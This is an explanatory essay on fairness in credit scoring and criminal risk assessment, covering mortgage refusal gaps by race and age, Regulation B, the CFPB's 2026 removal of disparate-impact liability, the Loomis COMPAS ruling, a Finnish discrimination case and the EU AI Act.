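Most large lenders first run an application through software that recommends whether to approve it. Among applicants the software recommended approving, lenders still refused 14.0% of Black applicants and 5.3% of white applicants. García and Garriga think human judgment may add further disparity, but they cannot rule out legitimate reasons because the public data leave out credit scores and savings. They estimate that missing factors only about a third as important as the recorded ones could account for the whole 7.8-point gap.

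Research with confidential data suggests that applicants' risk factors, including credit scores, explain most of the racial differences in mortgage refusals. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending*, by Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, a gap of only 1 to 2 percentage points remained after accounting for these factors, and risk factors missing from the data explained at least some of that.

This is good evidence that lenders rarely treat equally scored applicants very differently. It does not show that the lenders refused the right people, because it takes the credit score as given. If Blattner and Nelson are right, many minority applicants had low or uninformative scores despite being good risks, and an analysis that adjusts for the score counts their refusals as explained by it.

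Some lenders seem to have had a problem beyond the score. Maury, Suher and Zhang (2026), in *Enforcing Fair Lending*, collected all fair lending cases from 1991 to 2023. After lenders settled claims of discrimination against Black borrowers, they refused significantly fewer Black applicants, enough to close the gap with their competitors. Other banks in the same city also changed their decisions. A lender could refuse fewer applicants by ending unfair refusals or by relaxing its standards, and the fall in refusals alone does not show which it did.

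Lenders are now adding language models to their decision process, which could create a different problem. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, tested four small open models on 8,373 pairs of mortgage applications built from real refusals in five states. The applications in each pair had identical finances, but one home was in a mostly minority neighbourhood and the other in a mostly white one. Any consistent difference in a model's answers must come from the neighbourhood, which the model may be using as a stand-in for race.

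Agarwal and colleagues found that disparities can appear in the reasons for a refusal even when approval rates look similar. Telling the models to avoid bias did not reliably help and sometimes widened the gaps. It also increased the disparity in how often the models gave "Other" as the reason. An applicant who learns that their debts are too high can pay some off or correct a mistake, but one who is told only "Other" doesn't know what to fix or dispute. Larger models may behave differently, but a lender that checks only approval rates would miss disparities in the reasons any model gives.

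## The law on scoring by age and race

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974 and extended to race and age in 1976, prohibits some of the repairs described so far. US lenders may not add race to a credit model or set a separate threshold for each race. They may include age in a score, as long as nobody aged 62 or over loses points for it. That legal cut-off is far from the age of 25 that researchers use.

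### What a lender may do with age

The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes with official comments. Under *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, lenders "shall not consider race, color, religion, national origin, or sex" in any part of a credit transaction, unless another law permits it. A lender with a sound scoring system may use age to predict default, but it may not give the age of an elderly applicant (62 or older) "a negative factor or value". If a lender awards points by age band, elderly applicants must get at least as many points as the highest-scoring younger band.

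The scoring system must also be "demonstrably and statistically sound". Its developers must build it from reasonably recent data on past applicants, validate it by accepted statistical methods and recheck it periodically. A score built today on the German loans of 1973 to 1975 would not meet the requirement for recent data.

Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least 200 points, and three applicants each have 180 points before the lender counts their age. In the lender's data, borrowers aged 50 to 61 are the safest and earn 25 points. (All of these figures are invented.)

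| Applicant | Age points the data support | Age points under Regulation B | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 | 5 | 5 | 185 | Refused |
| Aged 45 | 20 | 20 | 200 | Approved |
| Aged 70 | 15 | At least 25 | At least 205 | Approved |

If the lender scored applicants on the data alone, the 70-year-old would get 195 points and be refused. The rule raises their score above that of the 45-year-old, who is a safer borrower according to the data. No such rule protects the 22-year-old, so the lender may refuse them for a shortfall entirely due to age.

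Lenders can also treat young applicants differently without awarding points for age. Some use one scorecard for people under 30 and another for everyone else, so the same credit history counts differently on each. The CFPB does not regard this as scoring age if the second card covers a wide range of ages that includes the elderly. If the lender gave people over 60 their own card, it would be scoring age and would have to make sure the card did not mark them down as a group.

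The rules are stricter when a loan officer decides. The officer may not refuse any of the three applicants because of their age, but may use age to interpret other facts. A short work history is less significant for a 22-year-old who has just started working. For the 70-year-old, the officer may consider whether their income will last until the loan ends, and whether the home would cover the debt if they died before then. The CFPB's example is an elderly applicant who does not qualify for a 30-year mortgage with a 5% down payment but might qualify with a larger down payment or a shorter loan.

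A lender may favour applicants aged 62 or over without limit. It may offer better terms to a younger age group only through a special purpose credit programme, which has a written plan and serves people who would otherwise probably be refused credit or pay more for it. The looser threshold for young applicants considered earlier for the German data would probably need such a programme in the United States.

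### Refusals of older mortgage applicants

The protection at 62 covers the points a lender gives for age, but older applicants can still do worse because of other facts about them. In *The Age Gap in Mortgage Access*, a Philadelphia Fed working paper, Amornsiripanitch (2023) studied about 5 million applications that single borrowers made between 2018 and 2020 to refinance a mortgage without taking out cash. Lenders refused 17.5% of them. The table shows how much more often lenders refused each group than a reference group, after adjusting for credit score, income, debt, loan size relative to the home's value, and the month and neighbourhood.

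| Group | Compared with | Extra refusals (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 50–59 | Aged 18–24 | 2.4 |
| Aged 60–69 | Aged 18–24 | 3.5 |
| Aged 70 and over | Aged 18–24 | 5.5 |
| Black applicants | White applicants | 2.6 |
| Hispanic applicants | White applicants | 1.6 |

The gaps for the two oldest groups are larger than either racial gap, but the gap for people in their fifties is slightly smaller than the one for Black applicants. The age gaps are smaller among people who applied to the same lender, but the pattern remains. The refusal rate rises gradually, without a jump at any particular birthday, by about 0.1 points with each year of age up to 69 and by about 0.33 points a year after that.

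These figures do not show that lenders break the law, or even that they use age. Few people under 25 have a mortgage to refinance, and those who do probably have unusually good finances. People who still have a mortgage in retirement may have unusually weak finances. Underwriters most often cited insufficient collateral to explain the difference, meaning that the home was worth too little for the loan, and this accounts for 50% to 70% of the gap for the three oldest groups. Amornsiripanitch suggests that some older owners can no longer keep up their homes.

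The gap also appears in a larger sample of 7.5 million applications for home purchases and refinancing, of which lenders refused 5.65% overall. According to the *Online Appendix* to the later version of the study, lenders refused people aged 70 and over about 2.4 percentage points more often than people under 30. The gap was about 5.3 points at fintech lenders, compared with 1.6 points at other lenders. If loan officers' prejudice were the main cause, the gap should be smaller at lenders that rely more on software.

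Lenders may also refuse older applicants more often because they are more likely to die before repaying. Refusals rise faster with age for men than for women, which fits men's higher death rates. The published version of *The Age Gap in Mortgage Access* also reports tests using the COVID-19 pandemic that point to mortality as part of the explanation. The law gives lenders some room to consider this risk, as the CFPB's example of the 30-year mortgage shows. Older borrowers also pay more for their loans. On home-purchase mortgages that Fannie Mae bought, borrowers of 70 and over paid interest rates about 0.1 percentage points higher than borrowers in their thirties, or roughly $250 more in the first year of a $250,000 loan. Survey data suggest that older borrowers shop around less.

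### The end of the effects test

Older applicants could once argue under ECOA that a lender's neutral-looking rule discriminated against them. Since 1977, Regulation B had recognised an "effects test", or disparate-impact liability. A practice that harmed a protected group more than others could be illegal even if the lender did not intend to discriminate, unless it served a legitimate business need that a less unequal practice could not meet as well.

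The final rule that the CFPB published on April 22, 2026 removed the effects test. For example, a lender might refuse everyone with fewer than three credit accounts, which would exclude a larger share of minority applicants because they more often have few accounts. If counting rent payments would predict default equally well and exclude fewer of them, the lender might have had to change its rule under the old regulation. Now ECOA requires a change only if the lender adopted the rule in order to exclude people by race, or applies it for that purpose.

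In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the bureau bases its reasoning mainly on the wording of the statute. ECOA forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, age and other traits, which in the bureau's view describes a lender's motive. The Fair Housing Act, by contrast, includes words about the results of an action ("otherwise make unavailable"). The Supreme Court gave those words central importance in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), which held that the act allows disparate-impact claims. Employment discrimination laws have similar words. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, had relied instead on congressional reports, including a 1976 Senate report that said courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices.

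Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Some critics argued that the Supreme Court had used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact, and that Congress would have known this when it passed ECOA three years later. Others pointed out that ECOA sets punitive damages partly by how far a violation was intentional, which seems to assume that some violations are not. The bureau replied that the damages provision could refer to degrees of intent, such as recklessness. Critics also noted that Congress had rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination.

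The hardest precedent for the bureau to explain concerns a different section of the Fair Housing Act, on home loans and other property transactions. The Supreme Court held that this section also allows disparate-impact claims, although its wording is close to ECOA's and does not mention effects. The bureau answers that the section exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, and that nobody would need this exemption unless using neutral factors could be illegal. ECOA's exemptions, by contrast, protect lenders who openly consider a protected trait, such as those who use age in credit scoring. This distinction is reasonable, but the Court did not say that its decision depended on it. Two federal appeals courts have found that ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, and two others have assumed so. The bureau discounts these decisions because none examined the statute's wording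 closely.

The bureau also argues that the effects test could push lenders to balance their decisions by race, which might violate the Constitution, and could discourage new ways of lending. Critics answered that the proposal gave no example of a lender that had done this. Their strongest practical objection is that intent is hard to prove with automated models. A flexible model can infer race from other facts without anyone planning it. Under the new official comment, a proxy for race is illegal only if someone designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people, so an accidental proxy seems to be allowed. The CFPB replied that disparate-impact liability could burden developers of AI models that might expand access to credit. It added that if neutral policies with unequal effects now create no liability under ECOA, that was Congress's choice.

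The rule also narrowed special purpose programmes. Commercial lenders could previously use race or sex to define who qualified for one. According to the bureau's summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*, they may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex, but the list does not include age. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, says in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that commercial programmes are practically eliminated.

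### What still applies

Lenders still cannot legally treat people differently because of race, and the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over home loans. A Black applicant who loses a mortgage because of a thin credit file could challenge the lender's rule. A 70-year-old whose refinancing fails could not do so under the Act, which does not cover age. The Act also does not cover most personal loans, car loans, credit cards or student loans. For those, anyone challenging a neutral rule must rely on state law, where it allows such claims.

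How much lenders will change is uncertain. One commenter on the proposal expected banks to keep their compliance programmes largely as they are, because states and private plaintiffs can still sue. Several lenders asked the bureau to confirm that they may still estimate applicants' race to check their own decisions. The bureau declined, saying the question was too detailed for a regulation. Without such estimates, a personal lender cannot run the kind of audit that found Black borrowers' risk underestimated on the fintech platform.

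On May 27, 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance, another nonprofit and two firms that test lending models for bias sued the bureau over the rule in a Washington, D.C., court. They argue that the bureau exceeded its authority and did not follow the required procedures. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), they also claim that the rule is invalid because of how the bureau's acting director was appointed. They may first have to show that they are entitled to sue. In 2018, a court dismissed an earlier case by the Alliance for lack of standing, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

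The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues, so it took effect on July 21, 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, reports that the last briefs are due on January 12, 2027. It predicts that the losing side will appeal and that the Supreme Court may well agree with the bureau.

### Massachusetts and Earnest Operations

In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced that Earnest Operations, a student loan company, would pay $2.5 million in a settlement over its automated underwriting. The attorney general's office objected to two of the company's scoring rules.

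One rule scored applicants partly on the "cohort default rate", the share of a college's former students who default on their loans. Two graduates with the same income and credit history could get different scores because of how other people from their colleges had repaid. The office alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. A score that relies on this rate, like one based on zip codes, can be calibrated and still lead a lender to reject many good borrowers.

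The other was a "knockout" rule that automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. Regulation B lets lenders consider immigration status, for example because someone on a temporary visa may leave the country, so the dispute was about using it to refuse applicants automatically. The office also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact.

No court ruled on these allegations. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models for unfair outcomes, keep written policies on how it uses them, and report to the attorney general. If the same case arose now, the college rule would be hard to attack under ECOA as the CFPB reads it, because the rule could have had its effect on Black and Hispanic applicants without anyone intending it. The state would have to rely on its own consumer protection law.

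### Loomis and the use of risk scores at sentencing

ECOA covers only credit. Limits on criminal risk scores come largely from the Constitution and state courts. The best-known ruling is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 decision in Eric Loomis's case. Prosecutors linked Loomis to a drive-by shooting, but he denied involvement. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores rating him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores, ruled out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

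Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS denied him due process for three reasons. The formula was a trade secret, so he could not check whether his score was accurate. The score described groups of people like him, although he had a right to an individualized sentence. The score also took his sex into account.

The court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and criminal records used in the score, even though he could not see how the company weighted them. Such a check lets a defendant correct a wrong date of birth, but it does not reveal a badly chosen weight for age, which Rudin and colleagues could only try to reconstruct years later. On the second point, the court accepted that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, but held that a judge may consider the score as long as it does not determine the sentence. On the third,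 it found that including sex makes the predictions more accurate, because men reoffend more often than women with similar records. Lenders may not use that reasoning, since Regulation B bars the use of sex in credit decisions even if it improves predictions.

Judges in Wisconsin may use COMPAS to help decide whether a low-risk offender could avoid prison, whether someone can safely live under supervision and what conditions to set. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give other reasons that support the sentence. The permitted and prohibited uses are hard to separate. If a low score can keep one defendant out of prison, a similar defendant with a high score goes to prison partly because of the score. The Broward sentencing records showed this pattern.

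The court also required every sentencing report with COMPAS scores to carry written warnings:

- The company treats the formula as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weights the factors.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on people in Wisconsin.
- Some studies have questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
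- Its operators must monitor and update it as populations change.
- Its developers built it for decisions by corrections departments, not for sentencing.

The warning about race is of little practical use to a judge. In Broward, error rates were unequal even though a given score meant about the same risk for both races. A judge who discounted every Black defendant's score in response would be treating people differently by race. None of the warnings covers how much of a score comes from the defendant's age, the information Stevenson and Slobogin think judges most need. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling binds only courts in Wisconsin.

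### Europe

A Finnish tribunal was much stricter about the use of group statistics in credit. In 2015, a man in his thirties applied online for credit to buy building materials, and the lender Svea Ekonomi refused him. He had no record of missed payments. The company had not looked at his income or finances, and had scored him by his sex, age, first language and place of residence. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. A woman or a Swedish speaker with the same application would have got the loan.

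In March 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled that this was discrimination on several grounds. The company had judged the man by how other people repaid, without assessing him individually. The tribunal ordered it to stop and threatened a fine of €100,000 if it did not. A US lender could not lawfully have scored sex either, but could have given a man in his thirties fewer points for his age if its data supported that. The decision does not settle whether a Finnish lender could use age as a minor factor in a score based mainly on a person's own finances.

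The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness and those that police, prisons and other law enforcement bodies use to assess the risk of reoffending. It classes both as "high-risk". Since February 2025, the Act has also banned tools that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. A tool that relies partly on a person's criminal record would probably count as high-risk rather than be banned.

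The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to check their training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, document how the system works, report its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee and override it. Under strict conditions, developers may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to find and correct bias. Private lenders must assess how a credit scoring system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it, and people refused partly because of a high-risk system's output can ask for an explanation of its role in the decision. But the Act does not set a maximum gap in error rates or specify whether scores must be calibrated or have equal false positive rates. The developers and users of a score like COMPAS could therefore meet all of these duties even if it wrongly flagged one group twice as often as another.

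These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must eventually make theirs comply. A private lender that adopts a scoring model before December 2027 and leaves it unchanged may therefore never have to meet the duties.
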